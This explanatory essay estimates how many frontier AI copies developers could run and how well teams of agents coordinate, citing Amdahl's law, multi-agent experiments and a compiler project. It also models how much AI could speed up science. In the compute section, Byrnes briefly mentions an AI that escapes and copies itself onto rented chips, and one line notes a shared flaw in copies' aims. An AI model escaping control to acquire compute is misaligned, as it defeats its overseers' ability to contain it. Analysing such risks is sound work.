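Amodei describes each instance as working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Epoch assumes people think at the equivalent of about 8.4 tokens a second, so an instance running at 35 tokens a second is only about four times as fast. In spot checks, Epoch measured 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The fastest of these is about seven times the assumed human rate.

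For the work Amodei has in mind, the thinking rate seems a fairer comparison than typing speed, because typing doesn't slow down a mathematician. The earlier figure of nearly 40 times came from the comparison with a typist.

The speed advantage may disappear altogether when measured by finished work instead of rate of output. At 35 tokens a second, a model would take between 48 minutes and eight hours to produce the tokens that GPT-5 needed for a task that takes a person an hour. Newer models may need fewer tokens, and an agent can sometimes split a job among several instances.

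An owner can buy more speed by running fewer copies. In an idealized version of Epoch's calculation, a 72-chip rack serves $B$ users at once, and each of them sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Serving all of them takes

$$t = \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B) \text{ milliseconds.}$$

The rack spends most of the 869 milliseconds reading the model's weights from memory 1,000 times, once per token, which it has to do whether it has one user or hundreds. With 87 users, each gets about 1,100 tokens a second and the rack produces 95,000 in total. With ten times as many users, 869, each gets about 770, only 30% less, and the total rises to 667,000. Past that point, arithmetic becomes the limit, and doubling the users halves everyone's speed while the total stays the same.

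Slowing the instances down increases the rack's total output only up to a point, but an owner who wants the fastest instances gives up most of that output.

Real racks are much slower than this because the chips also have to communicate. Epoch's fit to the benchmarks includes a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per token, which would limit even an instance with its own rack to about 200 tokens a second, or 24 times the human thinking rate. A common technique can raise that limit by using a small draft model to predict several tokens ahead and having the main model check them all at once. Amodei's range therefore looks reachable for a few instances, but not for all of them on this hardware.

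AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company would run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. This would use 6% of the company's compute, mostly on chips specialized for inference. The copies would do as much thinking as 50 million copies running at human speed.

### Whose compute counts

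For a single developer, the obvious starting point is the compute it already uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for five of the largest at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
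| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's compute had grown about 17-fold in two years. About half of it went to research and training and the other half to inference, so a developer with the same split could roughly double its AI workforce overnight by stopping all research and training and using that compute for inference.

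The five medians add up to 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were operating worldwide at the time, and that OpenAI's share was 10% to 15%. The rest ran other companies' language models, recommendation systems for social media feeds, image generators and much else.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued against Stewart Hunter and Taylor that the formula's numerator should be the world's total computing power. A company whose AI can do any remote job can turn rented chips into revenue, so it can outbid every other customer of the cloud providers and use the proceeds to rent more. If two companies have such AI, they bid against each other, and the chips run AI workers whichever company wins. Theft of the weights, or an AI that escapes and copies itself, would have the same result. Byrnes thinks the period in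 which only the developer's own chips matter is short and probably not very important.

Stewart Hunter and Taylor replied that existing contracts tie up a good deal of compute. They also thought rival developers would keep their chips, and that a government in charge of such a project might refuse to run it on hardware it didn't control.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much compute is counted. Epoch's October estimate used 480,000 H100 equivalents and had a median of 7 million worker-equivalents. The world's operating compute at the end of 2025 was 25 to 33 times that amount. If all of it had run GPT-5 with the same efficiency, the median would have been 175 to 230 million.

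Events since then have moved in the direction Byrnes expected, but more slowly. In 2026 xAI (now part of SpaceX) agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. The deal also covers part of a second site and costs Anthropic up to $15 billion a year. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. But absorbing everyone else's compute takes time. In an example from Epoch, two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five.

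A workforce that could do any remote job would presumably earn money faster than today's models, which would let its owner expand faster. Until that happens, one developer's share of hardware seems the better guide. A developer with 10% to 15% of the hardware in Li and Bye's forecast could run between 3 and 26 million frontier agents if it used all of that hardware for them. That supports Amodei's "millions" for around 2027, but a single owner would fall short of his 50 million unless its share grew or its model needed less hardware per copy.

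### Supply against demand

Hardware growth alone is quickly raising the number of copies that could run at once. Epoch AI finds that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 per year since 2022. It calculated in May 2026 that the number of tokens the world could produce with a model of fixed size grows by a factor of 3.4 per year.

More recent data suggest that raw compute is growing a little more slowly, but that chips are getting better at running agents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The capacity figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal for long jobs.

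Models are also becoming more efficient. Epoch found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a budget that pays for a million copies of a model this year would pay for 13 million equally good ones next year. The cost of running the best available model falls much less, because developers tend to spend the savings on bigger models and longer thinking. Copies of the newest models therefore stay scarce, which limits the size of an army of geniuses, at least in its early days.

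Demand seems to be growing around tenfold a year, faster than supply. Epoch bases this on Google's token counts and on an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View. Both are imperfect because they mix small models with large ones, and text that models read with text they write. In May 2026, the Blackwell chips could still have handled all of the world's traffic with a model like Kimi K2.6, as long as the requests were short or medium in length.

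The shortage of computing capacity appears when agents do long jobs. According to reports cited by Epoch, Apple lets some of its engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. The conversion from METR's tasks makes that equal to between 0.5 and 6 workers per engineer. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. All the Blackwell chips could supply 500 million tokens a second with 128,000 tokens of context.

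The instances in these estimates would therefore already be in use. Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. Until supply catches up with demand, a developer that wanted ten million agents for its own project would have to take most of the chips away from paying customers or outbid other companies for theirs.

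## What many copies working together can and cannot do

A company running a million copies of an AI system won't necessarily get a million times as much done as with one. It could give every copy a separate task, set them all to the same task and keep the best result, or divide one big task among them. How much the extra copies help depends heavily on which of these it does.

### Separate tasks and repeated tries

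Separate tasks are the simplest kind of work to share among many copies. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of research on human groups, gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. AI copies working on separate tasks don't need to know about each other, so output grows in proportion to their number until the owner runs out of separate tasks worth doing. OpenAI got most of its October 2026 mathematics results this way, with one agent per problem.

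Repeated tries help when a single attempt usually fails but somebody can tell when one has succeeded. If each try independently has a chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 tries will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of 500 will succeed 99% of the time. Repeated tries work well for mathematical proofs, because a computer can check formal proofs and discard the failures. Someone who asked for 500 business strategies would have no easy way to find the good one, because they would all look plausible.

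When the copies have no way to check their answers, they can vote. If each copy has a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, independently of the others, the majority of 101 copies is right about 98% of the time. But if the question is misleading and each copy has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

All of this assumes that the tries are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hard problems on the first try. If it has a 10% chance on every problem, 50 tries would solve nearly all of them. But if it always solves the same tenth and never solves the rest, the other 49 tries would solve no more problems. Real models are presumably somewhere in between.

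### Amdahl's law

Dividing up one project is harder. Suppose a project would take one worker 1,000 days. Any number of workers can share 900 days of that work, but the other 100 days are steps that must be done in order, such as deciding what to build before building it. Ten workers would need 90 days for the shared part and 100 for the rest, or 190 in total. A million workers would finish the shared part in 78 seconds, but the project would still take 100 days, which is only ten times faster than with one worker.

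In general, if workers can share a fraction $p$ of the work, then $n$ of them need $(1-p) + p/n$ of the original time, and the project speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel processors in 1967. However many workers there are, the speedup stays below $1/(1-p)$, which is 10 when $p$ is 90% and 100 when it is 99%. A million workers would get at least half of the ideal million-fold speedup only if the indivisible part of the 1,000-day project took no more than about 86 seconds.

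Faster workers can shorten the part of a project that extra workers can't. If each of the million also works ten times faster, the 100 days shrink to 10, and the project is 100 times faster than with one ordinary worker. But working faster doesn't shorten steps that wait on the physical world. If 50 of the 100 days are spent waiting for cells to grow, only the other 50 shrink, to five. The project then takes 55 days, which is about 18 times faster than with one ordinary worker. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, that even purely digital researchers would have to wait for their experiments and, to a lesser degree, for simulated ones.

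The law is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that coordination takes no time. It can also be too pessimistic, because it treats the share of work that can be divided as fixed, when people can often raise it. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, calls the ways of raising it "parallelization technology". In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many engineers there are, they have to go through several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once.

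A further problem is that extra researchers are useful only if they do different things. Two factories making the same robot produce twice as many robots as one, but, as Trammell points out, two teams writing the same paper produce little more than one team does.

### What copies have that human teams lack

Fred Brooks, a software engineer who had managed a huge project at IBM, argued in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from colleagues who are already busy, and a bigger team has more pairs of people who may need to talk.

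Copies largely avoid the time that new workers spend learning a project. A developer can copy an instance's memory along with its skills, so once one instance has spent a week learning a large program, the developer can make a thousand copies that already know it. Genewein and colleagues add that copies can pool what they learn, in some cases by directly sharing the adjustments to their weights. They caution that a record of what someone else did isn't always enough to learn to act well.

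A developer could also add AI researchers quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. They think a developer could probably run 20 times as many instances of an artificial researcher within hours by taking chips away from other work. AI researchers also presumably won't quit to start a competitor, which Trammell thinks could matter a lot.

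The second problem, communication, remains. A team of $n$ has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 28 pairs for eight agents, 120 for sixteen and about 500 billion for a million. Human organizations deal with this through layers of management. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI organizations could be flatter, since an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee. But an instance that can hold a million tokens in its context has room for only one token from each of a million workers. It could read their reports in batches or delegate to copies of itself, but it would then have to work from summaries, which leave things out.

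*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports an experiment on when coordination becomes a burden for teams of agents building web applications. As teams grew to about eight agents, each agent used fewer tokens. Beyond that size, tokens per agent rose again, and the total kept climbing. These figures measure token use, not speed, so a larger team might still be preferable when time is short.

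### What happened when agents worked in teams

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans research and hands parts of it to subagents, typically three to five at a time. Anthropic reports that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on the company's internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed.

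That is a large gain, but the team also did more computation. Anthropic found that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The team's advantage may therefore come mostly from using more tokens, with separate agents making it possible to use more than a single agent can use well. Anthropic also measured the gain on its own test, and it has a financial interest in the result because it sells tokens.

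Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT made a more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, both as single agents and in four kinds of team with up to four agents. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same maximum number of steps in total. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. The second had a coordinator, the third let the agents talk to each other, and the fourth combined the two. The table gives average success rates, a few of them calculated from relative changes reported in the paper.

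| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Working in a computer terminal | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse. The structure of the task explains much of this variation. Agents could divide up a question about a merger, with one reading regulatory news, another reading the company's filings and a third assessing the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, putting the stone in place and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that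 everybody could already see, and used up its steps on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is only a rough rule. In the table, the best teams gained slightly on office tasks, where a single agent scored 63%, and almost nothing in the terminal, where a single agent scored 34%. The full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results. All nine AI models tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

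Anthropic's study shows that a team can be a good way to use extra compute, while the controlled comparison tests whether a team makes better use of the same amount. An owner with a million idle copies would care about putting extra compute to good use. As long as chips are scarce, efficiency matters too, because every copy on a team could be doing something else.

Teams also fail in ways that a lone worker can't. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) draws on more than 1,600 records of teams in seven software frameworks and identifies 14 kinds of failure. It also notes that teams often bring minimal gains on popular tests. Some failures come from poor design, such as unclear roles, and some from agents that misunderstand each other or work from different versions of the facts. In others, nobody checks the result properly. Anthropic saw similar problems in early versions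 of its multi-agent system, which sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. In another case, one subagent researched the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

Checking seems especially important. Kim and colleagues used a measure based on records of the runs and found that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately, but only 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. The effect on finished work was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

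### Sixteen agents and a compiler

The most impressive of these projects had no coordinator. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The resulting compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux operating system.

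Each agent claimed a task by putting a small text file in a shared folder, so that the others would pick something else. At first this was easy, because the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests and each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was one giant task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so having 16 agents was no better than having one.

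Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established C compiler. He compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the kernel broke, the fault had to involve those files, so the agents could work on different bugs in different files. In terms of Amdahl's law, this raised the share of the work that could be done in parallel.

A person found that solution, and it relied on a finished compiler that people had spent decades improving. Few projects come with a correct answer to compare against. Carlini says he put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because agents with a flawed test will solve the wrong problem. He also didn't report what a single agent would have achieved with the same budget, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the result is due to teamwork.

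The compiler had serious flaws. Its output ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off, and near the end new features often broke old ones. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner thinks AI is automating software implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

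### Copies make the same mistakes

All 16 agents had the same weights and were looking at the same code, so they all ran into the same bug and fixed it. Trammell argues more generally that the biases of a model's instances are highly correlated. Even if every instance were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

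A simple calculation shows how expensive this can be. Suppose that $n$ copies each estimate some quantity, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging their answers is then as good as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}$$

independent estimates. This is Amdahl's formula again, with the correlation in place of the indivisible share of the work. If the correlation is 0.1, a million copies are worth no more than ten independent estimators, and if it is 0.5, no more than two. These values are only illustrations, and the real correlation surely depends on the task. The formula also covers only averaging, so it doesn't limit copies that do separate tasks, or repeated tries with a reliable check.

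Adding agents can even make a group more uniform. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) compares two methods for simulating a population of agents. With the older method, going from 100 to 500 agents raised the realism score only from 81.8% to 82.0% and lowered the diversity score from 43.2% to 33.3%. The newer method, which preserves more of the differences between agents, scored 85.3% for realism and 56.9% for diversity with 500 agents. The agents weren't solving problems, so this is only indirect evidence about an AI workforce, but it suggests that uniformity depends partly on how the system is designed.

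In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), two philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that uniformity matters even if every copy is brilliant. They rely partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that under certain conditions, a group of problem solvers with different methods can be expected to beat a group of the best individual solvers. The best solvers tend to get stuck in the same places, whereas someone with a different method can often carry on from where a colleague stopped.

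They also argue that uniform groups settle on an answer too early. For decades, most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers still took the bacterial theory seriously, and in 1984 it turned out to be right. A million copies that all found the 1954 study convincing might have dropped the theory completely.

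Letting the copies argue with each other doesn't reliably solve this. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which pressure to agree during a debate suppressed correct minority views. An owner could instead train the copies differently from one another, give them different information or mix models from several developers. Trammell expects AI teams will eventually be more diverse than human ones, since neural networks are much easier to alter than brains. Mixing models from several developers may help less than it seems to, because the models learn from much of the same text. A shared flaw in the copies' aims would be much more serious than a shared blind spot about ulcers.

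### Collective intelligence or collective stupidity?

Some researchers expect groups of AI agents to become far more intelligent than any single model, much like Bostrom's collective superintelligence. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, *Science*, March 2026), the best-known recent case for this view, argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. Language let people build on what others had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member fully understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy.

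Some researchers think the next step is agents that copy themselves when a problem gets difficult, give the copies different subtasks and combine the results. They also think AI agents will need institutions with defined roles, just as a courtroom has a judge and a jury no matter who fills those roles.

Evans and colleagues' main experimental evidence comes from single models. In earlier work, they found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between several viewpoints while reasoning, and that encouraging this makes the models more accurate on hard problems. This supports the idea that argument improves reasoning, but it's weak evidence that adding copies helps, since one instance can apparently hold the debate by itself.

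The network scientist Petter Holme, who admires Evans's work, replied on his blog that the argument sounds hollow. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* argues that human groups are collectively stupid as well as intelligent, and that science gets diminishing returns from its growing resources. Holme suggests that the two forces may now roughly cancel out, in which case AI that learned from human knowledge would reach the same limit as people. He doesn't claim to know this, and recommends that everyone, including him, stop arguing from analogies with human society. He also distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people with a stake in them. The essay he was answering has three authors, all on a research team at Google.

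Holme is right that the analogy can't settle the matter. His argument that there is a wall is less convincing, because the mathematical results of late 2026 went well beyond what people had managed. Diminishing returns in science may also mean only that the easy discoveries come first. But most of the October results came from single agents, so they give little support to the opposite view.

Most of the studies of people in AI Impacts' survey found that groups beat individuals, but the reasons apply unevenly to copies. In a 1924 study, people guessed the weight of an object, and averages over larger groups were more accurate, as expected when individual errors cancel out. Copies would gain less if their errors were correlated. In a 1932 study, groups of four solved logic puzzles much more often than individuals did. When a wrong suggestion was rejected on the hardest puzzles, it was usually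 by someone other than the person who had made it. Copies could benefit in the same way if they can spot each other's mistakes, but Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work is a reason to doubt that they can.

Larger groups of people didn't always do better either. In a 1952 study of games like Twenty Questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. A 2010 study found that a group's performance depended more on how well its members coordinated than on how intelligent they were.

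Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a group of identical models can be more than the sum of its parts. They think today's gains often come from working in parallel rather than from specialization. Still, they find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. That seems plausible for work that divides well, but the teams that wrote the compiler and took Kim and colleagues' tests had at most 16 agents. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time. The aim is to learn at what size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

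## How much faster science would go

Amodei expects powerful AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) forecasts that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress of all kinds in less than a decade. If the last century had gone that fast, the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

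Both forecasts are based on the argument that a shortage of skilled thinking is the main limit on research, that AI can supply large amounts of it, and that more of it leads to more discovery, though not quite in proportion. This argument holds up much better in some fields than in others.

### The research equation

Economists who study growth often describe research with one equation:

$$g_A = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

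Here $A$ is the level of knowledge, usually measured by productivity (how much an economy produces with the same labor and equipment). Its yearly growth rate is $g_A$, $L$ is the amount of research effort, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ captures duplicated work. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make knowledge grow twice as fast. If it is lower, growth less than doubles because researchers partly repeat each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ captures ideas getting harder to find. The larger it is, the more each advance slows later ones.

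Suppose AI raises research effort a thousandfold overnight. The growth rate then rises 1,000-fold if $\lambda$ is 1, but only 32-fold if it is 0.5 and 6-fold if it is 0.25. $\lambda$ is hard to measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, and mention work suggesting a value closer to 1 for AI. When a profession expands, it has to recruit less able people, and the resulting drop in output per person looks like duplication. Adding copies of an AI model avoids this drop because every copy is equally able. But copies that share the same blind spots probably duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would lower $\lambda$.

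After ten years, $\lambda$ matters much less than it does on the first day, because fast progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

| $\lambda$ | Initial rise in the growth rate | Years of ordinary progress in the first decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000-fold | 150 |
| 0.75 | 178-fold | 133 |
| 0.5 | 32-fold | 100 |
| 0.25 | 6-fold | 45 |

The last column assumes that effort stays at its new level after the jump. It also assumes that research effort used to grow by 4% a year and productivity by 1.25%, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculations, and sets $\beta$ to fit that history (which makes it $3.2\lambda$). If a year of ordinary progress means 1.25% growth, the number of such years in the first decade is

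$$\frac{\ln(1 + 0.04\lambda \times 1000^{\lambda} \times 10)}{0.04\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.75, the first 100 years' worth of progress takes less than four years, and the rest of the decade adds only 33 more years' worth.

### Ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the main evidence on $\beta$. It estimated that the number of researchers US research spending could pay for had grown 23-fold since the 1930s. Productivity growth fell over the same period, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41, halving every 13 years on average.

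"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also reports the 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed to keep chips improving. It found that research productivity fell in a similar way for crop yields, cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85% of the companies it studied. There were a few exceptions, including two areas of cancer research that became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining.

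Fields differ greatly in how quickly research gets harder. Bloom and colleagues put $\beta$ at 0.2 for computer chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. With these values, doubling the density of chips makes further research about 13% less productive, while doubling the economy's productivity makes it about 90% less productive. Many new researchers would therefore get much further in some fields than in others.

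### What a century in a decade would take

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a $\beta$ of 2.4, based on a later version of the same data. To make progress ten times faster right away, research effort has to increase by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5. It then has to grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace, because the difficulty of finding ideas also rises ten times faster. Over a decade, the total increase is about 620-fold.

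They think AI could easily provide this. They estimate that more efficient models and more chips together multiply the number of AI researchers the world could run by about 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows only fivefold a year in the decade after it matches human effort, which still multiplies it by ten million and produces over 300 years of progress.

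The gap between 620 and ten million leaves a lot of room for error. But the scenario doesn't seem "conservative", since it assumes that power shortages prevent larger training runs while the compute for running models still grows a thousandfold. The equation is also less reliable for such a large increase in effort, because economists fitted it to a period in which effort rose 23-fold over eight decades. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss an alternative suggested by Trammell, in which each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster, even if ideas don't get harder to find. They admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under this alternative.

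The same equation applies to Amodei's 50 million geniuses. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of human researchers at roughly ten million. Adding 50 million AI researchers who work at human speed would multiply total effort by six and produce roughly 25 years of ordinary progress in the first decade. If they worked ten times faster, effort would rise 51-fold and the decade would produce roughly 64 years of progress. This calculation assumes that every copy does research, and it underestimates the geniuses by counting each as an average researcher. Amodei's 50 to 100 years therefore looks plausible for research that consists only of thinking.

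### What more thinking can't speed up

Most research needs other things too. Amodei compares the situation to an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. He proposes asking of any task how much being smarter helps and how soon, and calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". He lists five things that limit these returns:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
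- **Missing data.** If nobody has collected the facts that would decide between two theories, a smarter theorist may not be able to choose either.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and public fears slow things down, as they did with nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

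Only the last of these limits is absolute. Amodei expects AI to work around the others over time, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals.

He is most optimistic about biology because he thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. This is a good argument that more intelligence would speed up progress a lot, though missed ideas always look more obvious in hindsight.

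Amodei limits his estimate to about a tenfold speedup because experiments require a certain number of rounds, and he is very skeptical of getting a century of progress in a single year. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on an economics blog, predicts slower progress because human, institutional and legal limits are stronger than he thinks. By contrast, a contributor to *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, doubts that anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks are unavoidable.

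The economist Benjamin Jones quantifies this disagreement in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a set of tasks that must all get done, so the slowest ones largely determine the pace. He then asks what would happen if AI became infinitely good at some of the tasks.

Suppose AI makes tasks that used to take up half of a laboratory's budget free and instant. Only the other half of the work still takes time, so the pace doubles. The laboratory can also spend the money it saved on the remaining tasks, which doubles the pace again. Progress becomes four times faster, rather than twice as fast as Amdahl's law alone would predict. But the second doubling happens only if more money can speed up the remaining tasks. Hiring technicians can speed up some of them, but a study that has to wait for mice to age will take just as long.

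The table gives the maximum speedup in both cases. Jones assumes that machines account for a third of research spending today.

| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Maximum if money speeds up the rest | Maximum if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None (existing machines become perfect) | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 225 | 15 |

Even these limits are optimistic, because they apply only if microscopes and particle accelerators also become infinitely productive. If AI can do only half of what machines do in research, the 2.25 in the first row falls to 1.44.

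In this model, the share of research tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. However clever the AI is, it can't speed up research tenfold until it takes over about half of what researchers do. Jones bases the strength of the bottlenecks partly on a study of human research teams, which is only indirect evidence about AI. He also points out that his computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but his own field, economics, hasn't sped up by anywhere near that much.

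### Mathematics, drugs and particle physics

Mathematics is close to the ideal case for faster science because it needs hardly any equipment. According to *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026), OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow that mathematicians had been unable to answer since the 1930s. The hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October 2026 also fit the forecast of a sudden acceleration. The human part remains slow because somebody still has to read papers like the one that Moshkovitz found unreadable.

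Theoretical physics may be similar. Walker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* reports that in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found a pattern in how gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, scatter off each other. Physicists had studied these interactions for 40 years.

Drug development is very different. Insilico Medicine, for example, used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. At the end of 2019, the company identified the protein that the drug blocks. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that the company's records for getting from nothing to a drug candidate are 9 to 18 months, but that after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

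In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the drug to the first patient in its Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The company calls this the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. It hopes for results in December 2029 and approval in September 2030, almost 11 years after it found the drug's target. If the design stage took 18 months, an AI that did it instantly would have cut the total time by only about 14%.

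The trial is also needed to find out how well the drug works. In an earlier study, patients who took 60 mg a day gained an average of 98 ml of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 ml. But AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 95% confidence intervals of 11 to 186 ml for the drug and −116 to 76 ml for the placebo. These overlap, so the benefit could be much smaller than the averages suggest.

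Part of the remaining wait may be avoidable. Each of the 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and greater intelligence can't shorten that. But Proffitt reports that the company doesn't expect to enroll the last patient until November 2028, so recruitment takes more than two years. Better organization and more hospitals could speed up recruitment.

More effective drugs would also shorten trials. Amodei points out that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, and that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. AI workers could also develop many drugs at once. Even if each drug took ten years, a thousand of them would transform medicine within a decade or so, although a thousand trials of this size would need 320,000 volunteers.

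Experimental particle physics may gain the least. Amodei says theorists already have plenty of ideas but lack the data to choose between them. He isn't sure superintelligence would help much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

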